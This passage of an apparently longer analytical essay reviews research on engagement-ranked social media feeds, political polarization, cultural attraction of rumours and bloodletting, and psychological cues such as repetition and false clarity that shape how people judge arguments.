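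A better test is to change the feed and ask people how they like it. On Bluesky, Brady and colleagues' third feed reduced the influence of extreme users and the most prolific posters. After the election, its users reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. It tested five programs that favoured constructive posts, added reliable news or replaced some political content. But users of these feeds reported slightly worse experiences than the control group.

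Their use of the platforms barely changed, though. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A company's fear of losing its audience therefore looks exaggerated. The small changes also weaken the comparison with slot machines, where the Productivity Commission expected any measure that reduced harm to reduce revenue as well.

### Does it change what people believe?

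The most consistent effects are on beliefs about other people. In 2023 Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users who had just posted about politics how outraged they felt, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the posts. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported feeling. *Joining the gender war online* notes that this error made political groups seem more hostile to people. The error was larger among those who used social media heavily for political news.

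Ranking adds to the error by changing which posts people see. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranked feeds contained too many moral and emotional posts that favoured the reader's own side, so readers overestimated how normal it was to post them and then said they intended to post more. On Bluesky, the ranked feed likewise made people see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But the feed didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared over two months.

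Optimizing for engagement produced these false beliefs, so they support the argument from precedent. However, no post argued for them. A person who takes a biased sample of posts as typical is making an ordinary statistical mistake, like someone who judges the crime rate from the evening news.

For years, researchers lacked evidence that feeds change political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded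 sources also found no effect on polarization.

Critics have objected that 2020 was an unusual year. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* notes that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ordinary feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore compared with a feed that had less misinformation than usual. This is a serious objection to the experiment's findings about misinformation, but a weaker one to its findings about attitudes. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of such changes might cancel out.

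Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, avoided this problem by changing only one kind of post. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, covered 1,256 users of X in summer 2024. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some users and added such posts for others. Users saw their feeds unchanged for three days, then with these changes for a week.

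People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results are only just statistically significant, but the opposite treatments moved people in opposite directions, which would seldom happen by chance. The sizes of the effects are less trustworthy, because they were nearly equal even though one treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts and the other increased them by only 23%. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey after the experiment ended.

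Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect with about three years of growth in American polarization, which makes it sound larger than two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect is also little evidence about X's ordinary ranking program, because they found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking program may still raise the number of hostile posts indirectly.

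In Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. The effect on the full index of polarization was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. The extension could not change feeds on people's phones, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey, so the true effect of changing a whole feed could be larger.

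Gauthier and colleagues found the clearest effect on opinions about issues. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and assigned each person's feed at random. The results depended on which feed people had used before.

| Outcome | Chronological users who switched to ranked | Ranked users who switched to chronological |
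|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Disliked Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Their proposed explanation is that X's program promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. These people kept following the activists after the ranking stopped, so switching it off did not undo the effect. This would also explain why the experiment with Meta found no effect, since nearly all its participants had used ranked feeds for years.

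That is plausible, but the two columns describe different people. Only 24% of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand. The ranked feed was the default, so most of that 24% had presumably chosen to leave it, and they may be easier or harder to influence than other users. The first column is also based on only 1,206 people, and its effects are uncertain by several points either way.

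If the finding holds, a feed can shift opinions, but the feed in the experiment did so by showing people more content from one political side, as partisan newspapers have done for centuries. The experiment did not test single posts, so it does not show whether any post was an exploit in this argument's sense, meaning that it convinced people more than its merit deserves. It also does not show whether the new opinions were better or worse supported than the old ones.

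An online experiment by Burton and colleagues comes closest to measuring merit. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that simple changes to how a program selects content affected how accurate people's beliefs were and how far apart they were. The setting was artificial, and participants did not have their friends or usual news sources to consult. The experiment would be worth repeating on a real platform with questions that have known answers.

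All of the field experiments could miss a larger effect because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's feeds, and the rewards for writers, stay the same. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and newspapers would have less reason to produce it, and an experiment on individual users cannot detect that. This is a good reason not to treat the null results as final, but it is not evidence that the larger effect exists.

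### Division without ranking

Some of these problems may come from how people behave rather than from ranking algorithms. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 simulated users, each run by a language model with a biography based on a real American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and they soon sorted themselves by party. On a scale where −1 means everyone follows only their own side and 0 means an even mix, they averaged −0.84. A tenth of the users held 75% to 80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

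Larooij and Törnberg describe this platform as free of complex ranking, but half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Their chronological version is a fairer test of a feed without engagement ranking. It spread attention much more evenly, but users still sorted themselves by party, and the link between extreme views and popularity became stronger. A version that favoured empathetic and well-reasoned posts weakened that link, but improved the sorting score only from −0.84 to −0.74.

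Simulated users are weak evidence of how real users behave. A language model trained on internet text has learned from examples of partisans' online behavior, so it may reproduce habits that people learned on ranked feeds. Researchers use such simulations mainly because real platforms are hard to test. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) recommends them for comparing several changes before trying any on people, which seems reasonable.

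Evidence from real users also suggests that feeds are only part of the cause. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, tracked hostility on Twitter through 2020, a US election year, and found that events outside the platform drove every major shift. The most hostile and politically uniform networks then magnified these events. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that a small group with strong prior interests seeks out much of the false or inflammatory content online, contrary to the common view that ranking algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to it. They also found little evidence that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

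Neither finding contradicts the Bluesky experiment, because ranking can raise outrage in a feed by 37% or even 80% while most of a country's political hostility has other causes.

### Addictive design in court

Courts have considered a different complaint, that platforms are hard to stop using. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, one day after a New Mexico verdict against Meta (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million over designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

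In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. The companies appealed in July. According to Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026), another trial of Meta began in August, with up to $1 trillion in damages at stake. Final awards are often far smaller than the maximum.

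A verdict of this kind settles only whether a company is liable for harm to one person, not how many other users the same design harms or whether they are addicted in the medical sense. The World Health Organization and the American Psychiatric Association recognize gambling disorder, but neither lists social media addiction as a diagnosis.

Researchers disagree about how common social media addiction is, partly because they measure different things. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. They think most heavy users have a strong habit, and that calling it an addiction makes people feel less able to change it.

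Self-control problems may be more useful to look for than a diagnosis. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use their phones less and offered them a tool for setting their own limits. From how people responded, they estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model of how habits form, but it fits what Schüll heard from gamblers in Las Vegas, who kept playing even though they knew what the machine was doing to them.

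## Beliefs that spread through cognitive appeal

Rumours, folk remedies and stories about spirits spread long before any company measured engagement. People forget most of what they hear and change much of the rest when they repeat it. After many retellings, the surviving versions are mostly those that people find easy to remember and want to tell. This process is a search that nobody directs, and it has run for thousands of years in every human population. Because it selects ideas that people retell, it is a closer precedent for optimized ideas than candy or slot machines, although people also retell stories they doubt.

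### Memes and cultural attraction

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that culture consists of units, which he called memes, that people copy much as organisms copy genes. Copying errors produce variants, and the variants that people copy most become common. His examples included a chain letter that threatens doom to anyone who fails to pass it on. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) contrasts this account with the older picture of a marketplace of ideas, in which true ideas win.

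In 1996, the anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined a different account, known as cultural attraction. People seldom copy a story word for word. They keep the gist and rebuild the details, and different people tend to rebuild them in the same way. In an example from Edge, a science website, someone tells what is evidently Little Red Riding Hood but forgets to say that the grandmother comes out of the wolf's belly. The next teller will probably put her rescue back in, perhaps without noticing that it was missing, because the story is more satisfying when both the girl and her grandmother get out. Sperber calls the fuller version an attractor, because retellings drift back towards it.

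Selection among memes works only if people copy accurately. Gil-White (2008) explains that genetic adaptations can accumulate because mutations are small and rare, so the offspring of a successful organism closely resemble it. If every teller changed a story substantially, an improved version would usually disappear before it could spread. Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, adds that culture has nothing like a germline, the line of cells that carries genes from parent to child. Someone learning to tie a bowline can watch another person tie it, but has to rebuild the skill himself.

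A teller who never heard the appealing version may recreate it, so attraction doesn't depend on accurate copying. It also doesn't require anyone to prefer that version or intend to mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now agree that both processes can occur and disagree mainly about how much each contributes.

Suppose a story has a true version and a more appealing false one. At each retelling, the true version turns into the appealing one with probability 0.10, and the appealing one turns back with probability 0.02. If everyone starts with the true version, the share of people telling the appealing one after n retellings is

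p(n) = 0.833 × (1 − 0.88ⁿ)

| Retellings | Share telling the appealing version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 50 | 83% |

The share settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, even if everyone starts with the false version. So after enough retellings, a version's popularity is no evidence of whether it came first.

Copying with selection would spread the appealing version more slowly at first. Suppose people copy perfectly, one person in a thousand starts with the appealing version, and people pass it on 20% more often than the true one. The appealing version then reaches half the population after 38 rounds of retelling, compared with eight under attraction. But under selection its share would keep rising towards 100%, while under attraction it stops at 83%.

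*The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (Claidière and Sperber, 2007) argues that when attraction and selection both operate, both affect the outcome, whereas in an earlier model selection alone decided it. The example supports this view. If people who know the true version pass it on 20% more often than people who know the appealing one, the appealing version settles at 50% instead of 83%. If they pass it on twice as often, it settles at about 20%. A modest preference for sharing the truth makes the false version much less common but doesn't eliminate it, because tellers keep recreating it.

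### Disgusting stories

The probabilities in that example are invented, so it doesn't show whether real stories change and spread this way. Heath and colleagues tested disgust, partly because it isn't obvious that people would want to share a disgusting story. They asked 63 students to rate 112 urban legends, which are modern stories told as true. When a story's disgust was one standard deviation higher, students' predicted willingness to pass it on was 0.27 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.34 for plausibility. The effect of disgust appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how informative the stories were.

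Their second study is stronger because it changed the stories. The researchers gave 42 students a mild, medium or very disgusting version of each of 12 legends. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. In the mild version he notices the smell and doesn't drink, in the medium one he drinks the soda, and in the most disgusting one he also swallows pieces of the rat. On a seven-point scale, students were 0.71 points more willing to pass on the most disgusting versions than the mild ones, while the medium versions did no better. Students also found the most disgusting versions the least plausible. Other things being equal, they preferred plausible stories, but the extra disgust outweighed the loss of plausibility.

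For half of these legends, the version already in circulation was the most disgusting one, and the researchers had trouble thinking of anything worse. For the other six, they wrote a more disgusting version, and students preferred it to the original in four cases. Six legends are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that ordinary retelling had not made the legends as appealing as they could be, and that a few people could make some of them more appealing by deliberately trying.

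Students may not actually share the stories they say they would, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with rats, raised the chance of a listing on one more site by about 20%. These listings only indirectly measure how widely people told the legends, because the people running the sites chose which ones to include.

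Emotion also helps people remember stories. Stubbersfield had 120 people recall urban legends in chains of three, with each person reading what the previous one had remembered. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than mild ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The preference for disgusting stories therefore seems to be part of a more general preference for emotional ones.

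### What a mental ability is for and what triggers it

In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, Sperber and Hirschfeld explain why so many people change stories in the same direction, starting from the fact that a mental ability responds to more than it evolved to handle. In their terms, an ability's proper domain is what it evolved to handle, and its actual domain is everything that triggers it. Many insect-eating birds, for example, can recognize and avoid wasps. Hover flies are harmless and good to eat, but they have evolved black and yellow stripes, so they fall within the actual domain of the birds' wasp detector though not its proper domain.

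People deliberately create things that fall within the actual domains of each other's mental abilities, because triggering an ability reliably gets attention. Masks and caricatures trigger face recognition without being faces. A face with make-up is within the proper domain because it is a real face, but it may look younger or healthier than it is. Sperber and Hirschfeld call such products superstimuli, another word for supernormal stimuli, because they often exaggerate the features that matter most.

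Sperber and Hirschfeld extend the term "superstimulus" from objects to ideas. Few people in modern societies meet a wolf outside a zoo, but wolves are common in folklore and children's books, and children come to believe early, and wrongly, that wolves are dangerous predators of people. Sperber and Hirschfeld conclude that the wolf in these stories has become a superstimulus for the ability to think about animals. That is plausible, but they report no experiment comparing people's responses to storybook wolves and real ones.

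Their account also assumes that the mind consists largely of specialized abilities, which they acknowledge is controversial. The distinction between the two domains doesn't depend on that assumption, because it applies equally to learned responses.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued that ideas about supernatural beings are easy to remember and reason about because they combine a few striking violations of our expectations with otherwise normal behaviour. A ghost that passes through walls violates a basic expectation about solid objects, but it has beliefs and desires, so people can guess what would offend it. A zebra with red and blue stripes is strange but violates no such basic expectation, and a religion is unlikely to form around it. Researchers call ideas like the ghost minimally counterintuitive. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) list them among five kinds of content that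 may help a story spread, along with emotion, social information, information useful for survival, and stereotypes.

The evidence on memory is mixed. In 2001, Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof had people retell stories in chains. After three retellings, counterintuitive items had survived better than ordinary ones, but so had items that were merely bizarre. Strangeness in general may therefore explain much of the result. In 2006, Lauren Gonce and colleagues found that the advantage depended on context, and that people who read the items in a plain list remembered ordinary ones better. Even if the advantage is real, memory alone can't explain why people worship some counterintuitive beings and treat others as cartoon characters.

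### Bloodletting

For about two thousand years, European doctors drew blood to treat almost every disease. *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) considers three explanations for the practice's success: that it worked, that prestigious ancient doctors recommended it, and that people find the idea attractive.

Anthropological records suggest that the first two explanations are incomplete. They describe bloodletting in 60 cultures across every inhabited continent, including many with no link to European medicine. Healers used it for different illnesses and in different ways. A common belief was that "bad blood" caused the illness and had to be removed. In 11 of the 14 cultures for which the location of the cut is recorded, healers at least sometimes cut where the patient felt pain. European doctors more often cut elsewhere,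 as their theories required.

Miton and colleagues then had Americans pass stories from one person to the next. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. When the healer in a story cut far from the pain, retellers often moved the cut closer, and they made the opposite change much less often. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting. Some participants may have recognized bloodletting, but they probably knew the European version, and moving the cuts closer to the pain made the stories less like it.

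These chains measured what people remembered, not whether they would choose to bleed a patient. They are therefore good evidence that the idea has an attractor, but weaker evidence that the attractor made people believe in the treatment. Authority surely helped persuade people in Europe. In Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, Sperber observes that people can find it easier to trust something they don't fully understand, because they can't judge it on its merits. Few patients could have judged the theory that illness came from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

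*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) compiles figures from nineteenth-century hospitals, mostly in Europe. Of the pneumonia patients who were bled, 19.9% died, compared with 12.8% of those who received other treatments. These averages mix different hospitals and decades. In Edinburgh, the death rate fell from 34.3% to 2.6% after one doctor gave up bleeding, a drop too large to attribute to that change alone. In Stockholm, with over a thousand patients in each period, it fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%, which could be chance. Brabin suggests that losing iron may have helped some patients by depriving bacteria of it. The harm from bloodletting in pneumonia may therefore have been small, but nothing in these figures suggests a benefit that could justify it.

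Doctors could see whether their patients lived, but they didn't notice that bleeding was the worse treatment for pneumonia because about four in five of the patients they bled recovered, and each recovery looked like a success. If the true death rates were 19.9% with bleeding and 12.8% with the alternative, a doctor would have needed about 420 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. Hardly anyone kept such records before the French physician Pierre Louis began to publish his in 1828, and even he mainly compared early bleeding with late bleeding.

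### Does false news spread faster?

The internet lets researchers watch ideas spread instead of reconstructing their history. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi et al., 2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organizations had rated the stories, and they agreed at least 95% of the time. False stories spread faster and to more people than true ones. The top 1% of false cascades (chains of sharing that start from one tweet) reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true cascades rarely reached more than 1,000.

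The comparison covers only stories that fact-checkers had examined. Fact-checkers have little reason to check an ordinary football result, so the finding applies to disputed stories and doesn't show that most popular news is false.

*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), by Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, re-examined the Twitter data and compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Among these stories, the differences in the shape of the sharing cascades disappeared. Many people had taken the original finding to mean that false news spreads through unusually long chains of sharing. But a platform that looked only at the pattern of sharing could not tell a true story from a false one of the same size (Stanford News, 2021).

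This reanalysis doesn't refute the finding about reach, because it matched stories by size and so couldn't test for a difference in reach. Juul and Ugander conclude that false stories are mainly more infectious, meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. A slight advantage in appeal could be enough to double a false story's average reach. If each sharer prompts 0.90 others to share on average, the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.90), or 10, sharers. At 0.95 it has 20.

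Vosoughi et al. suggest that the advantage comes from novelty and emotion. Acerbi (2019), in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, looked for a wider range of appealing features, such as threats, disgust and gossip. He examined 260 articles from websites on two lists of misinformation sources, and most contained some of these features. He argues that misinformation is high-quality information if quality means "psychological appeal" rather than truth. All the articles came from suspect websites, however, so his figures don't show whether accurate news, such as a tabloid's true stories about murders and celebrities, contains fewer of these features.

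### Are such beliefs idle?

A belief that spreads widely may do little harm if people don't act on it. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who worked on the bloodletting study, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people repeat many false beliefs, and may sincerely assent to them, without drawing the obvious conclusions. In 2016 a false rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children he believed were held there. Others who said they believed the rumour did little more than leave the pizzeria one-star reviews.

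Mercier is probably right about many rumours. Acerbi similarly describes people as fairly wary learners and calls the evidence that online misinformation has much effect "at best, mixed". Some urban legends do change behaviour, but mostly in ways that take little effort. A parent worried about tampered Halloween candy, for example, can inspect it in a minute. In a 1985 poll, 60% of American parents worried that strangers might tamper with their children's candy, although the sociologist Joel Best found only a few minor injuries in the incidents reported since 1958.

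Bloodletting is a much harder case for him. Patients, doctors and merchants all acted on the belief that it worked, often at considerable risk or expense. In the Paris and Boston hospitals that Brabin studied, pneumonia patients who survived had lost an average of 830 millilitres of blood. George Washington asked his doctors to bleed him during his last illness, and they took more than two litres. In the 1830s, France imported about 40 million leeches a year.

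Mercier could reply that sick people want some treatment, and that the alternatives were often poor too. Patients who refused bloodletting might receive antimony or mercury compounds instead, so believing in it may have harmed them less than it seems. This is a fair point about how irrational the patients were, but it also shows where the idle-belief argument stops applying. Acting on the pizzeria rumour meant doing something dangerous that most people had no other reason to do. A patient with pneumonia was going to seek treatment anyway, and the belief only had to influence which one. The same applies to a voter already at the polling station or an investor with money to invest.

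### When appeal and truth pull together

Cultural attraction can also lead people to good ideas. Builders in many parts of the world use similar methods to make dry stone walls, which have no mortar, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes gravity among the reasons. An apprentice can't just copy his teacher's wall, because every stone is different, but his wall falls down if he misunderstands the method.

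In the two-version example, this kind of feedback raises the probability that the false version turns back into the true one. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the false version settles at 50% instead of 83%. If it rises to 0.50, the false version settles at 17%, even though people find it just as appealing and invent it just as often as before.

Beliefs about plants and animals also show the importance of feedback. Sperber and Hirschfeld note that folk classifications of living things are similar around the world and closely match scientific ones. The species differ in visible ways, and people who live by hunting or farming see them constantly. The mental ability behind these classifications also produces the storybook wolf when people learn about an animal only from other people. The ability is equally appealing to use in both cases, but experience keeps correcting the result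 only when people see the species for themselves.

Some true ideas have to spread against people's intuitions. *Talk by Helena Miton* contrasts bloodletting with vaccination, which works but meets hostility because several cognitive mechanisms make its benefits hard to believe. Letting something bad out of a sick body seems more sensible than injecting a healthy child with material from a disease. Vaccinated people also can't see the illness they would otherwise have had. The benefit shows up only in case counts from a large population, and people who didn't do the counting have to decide whether to trust them.

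## The cues by which people judge arguments

A parent deciding about a vaccine has to judge an explanation by signs such as whether it makes sense to her and whether the person giving it seems to know the subject. The argument from precedent depends on the assumption that people judge arguments in general this way, and experiments support it. However, most of those experiments measured small changes in how people rated statements they knew little about and cared little about.

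### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen explains why people have to rely on such signs. He lists things he had failed to check that week, including his children's new vitamins and a new doctor's background. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a rough way to decide when to stop looking. It has to work before an investigation is complete, since otherwise it would save no effort.

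In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen proposes that people often judge arguments by the feeling of clarity that normally comes with understanding. They take confusion as a reason to keep thinking and clarity as a reason to stop. This is sensible as long as the feeling usually accompanies understanding. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, explain new events and pass the explanation on, and all of this feels good.

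A system of ideas can produce a feeling of understanding without actual understanding. Its designer can give it simple categories and one explanation for a great many events. A writer who doesn't care about accuracy can choose whatever feels clearest. Nguyen adapted this point from his mother, who told him that fast food tasted better than her cooking because its makers didn't have to make it nutritious. The system doesn't have to survive close study, because readers who feel they understand it will stop examining it before they reach the flaws.

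The clearest possible account is certainly at least as clear as the clearest true one, because true accounts are among the possible ones. This doesn't establish how much clearer it is, if at all, and true accounts have an advantage. A mechanic who understands engines keeps explaining new faults correctly, and so keeps getting the feeling of clarity. A false account needs some other way to stay satisfying when events contradict it.

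Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's first case. A theory in which a hidden group controls events can explain almost anything, including why sincere people reject the theory. It can also predict that journalists and scientists will attack it. When they do, believers count the attack as a successful prediction and as another event the theory easily explains. One Flat Earth filmmaker told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable". Such theories do best on subjects like morality, where mistakes are harder to see than in building a wall.

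Nguyen's second case is the use of numbers to represent values. A university where he once worked made him enter his students' test scores into a database, which automatically used them as evidence about the course, the department and the university's "core values". Multiple-choice scores in critical thinking even counted as evidence of moral reflection. He could see how everything connected, and he could justify his teaching in terms that everyone there accepted. Administrators often have good reasons to collect such numbers, but people may stop asking whether a number measures what they care about, which makes it harder to notice when Goodhart's law has taken effect.

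Nguyen describes the account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. His two cases fit it well, but conspiracy theories also give believers company and someone to blame, and numbers also help institutions make decisions. Experiments can separate these influences by changing one cue while keeping the content of a claim the same.

### Repetition

People find a statement easier to process the second time they read it, and they seem to treat this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure trivia and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

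Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow normal curves, a repeated statement will get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect varied widely with the conditions:

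| Studies | Average effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| People judged truth at first reading | 0.10 |
| A cue at first reading indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 |

These averages come from studies that also differ in other ways, but they suggest that repetition matters much less once people have asked themselves whether a statement is true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference across the studies. However, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) found in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* that warnings made people more sceptical at first reading and weakened the effect.

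Repetition made true and false statements more believable by about the same amount. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reports that it also makes people more confident in their judgements, whether or not the statement is true. But Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach showing that relying on fluency works well when people encounter more true statements than false ones. Experimenters have reversed the effect by teaching people to associate fluency with falsehood, so this response can adapt to experience.

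A campaign with enough money can repeat any sentence, so repetition is not a feature of an argument. But a search over wording could make a text easier to read, which might bring some of the benefits of repetition.

### Borrowed moments of insight

In the experiments closest to Nguyen's idea, researchers give people a sudden feeling of insight and then ask them to judge a claim. For *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) had 300 people solve anagrams that accompanied factual claims. People rated a claim as truer when they had solved its anagram, even if the claim was false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" moment.

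Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, then tested claims that are hard to prove or disprove. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful" followed by the letters "oinliusl", and had 15 seconds to unscramble them into "illusion". On a 12-point scale, people rated claims 0.86 points truer (about 0.23 standard deviations) when they had an aha moment than when they did not. In a repeat with another 1,500 recruits, the difference was 0.82 points (about 0.25 standard deviations). Both effects are well below the earlier figure.

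People who already think free will is an illusion may find that anagram easier to solve, so belief could cause some of the insight. A comparison with people who saw no anagrams avoids this problem and also found higher ratings in the anagram group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who never or always had an aha moment. These exclusions removed over a third of the anagram group and could not apply to the comparison group.

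In their second experiment, everyone solved anagrams. People who unscrambled the last word of a claim and judged the claim immediately rated it 6.94 on average. Those who solved the anagram ten seconds before seeing the claim rated it 5.98, the same as people who rated claims before solving anything. The effect may last less than ten seconds. But the second group also solved the anagram without the sentence around it, so the effect may instead depend on the insight seeming to be about the claim. That would be less reassuring, because a good conspiracy theory provides insights about its own claims.

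Aha moments carry information about whether a solution is correct. *What about False Insights* reports that people have stronger ones when they solve a puzzle correctly than when they get it wrong. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes a way to produce false insights reliably, by showing people related words and then anagrams that look like a word they expect. Even these false insights felt weaker than true ones. People could use this difference as another cue, though someone who has only one explanation has nothing to compare it with.

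### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether mentioning the brain makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further.

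All groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But novices and students taking a neuroscience class were more satisfied with bad explanations when the explanations mentioned the brain. Experts were not, and mentioning the brain made them less satisfied with good explanations.

Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect of the same kind. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations among non-experts, and signs that some null results had gone unpublished. The effect was larger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convinced they were or their verdicts in a mock trial. This fits Nguyen's description of false clarity, but suggests that a feeling of understanding doesn't fully carry over into belief.

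Brain pictures are far less persuasive than early reports implied. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When these were combined with the original data, ratings with and without a brain image differed by only 0.07 points on a 4-point scale. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) likewise found that brain pictures made neuroscience text no more persuasive.

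*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of the curse-of-knowledge explanations, collected over several years from 887 German biology and biochemistry students. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the bad one's. In an online study of 430 people, also reported in the paper, adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. People at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, but by surprisingly little.

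Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people also preferred longer explanations, and that length and neuroscience independently increased an explanation's appeal. The features of the gull chicks' red rod added up in a similar way. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* mentions that people like explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label. Language models also seem to be more persuasive when their text is denser with factual claims. A search could therefore combine several small effects, although they may not keep adding up.

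According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared explanations directly usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain. So direct comparison protects people less when the weaker argument has an attractive feature that the stronger one lacks.

### Sentences that only sound deep

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues asked 280 Canadian students to rate the profundity of ten sentences that computer programs had assembled from impressive words, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The average rating was 2.6, on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound". Students who did better on problems with a tempting wrong answer gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33). In 2020, Pennycook and David Rand found that people who rated such sentences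 as more profound also tended to rate fake news headlines as more accurate.

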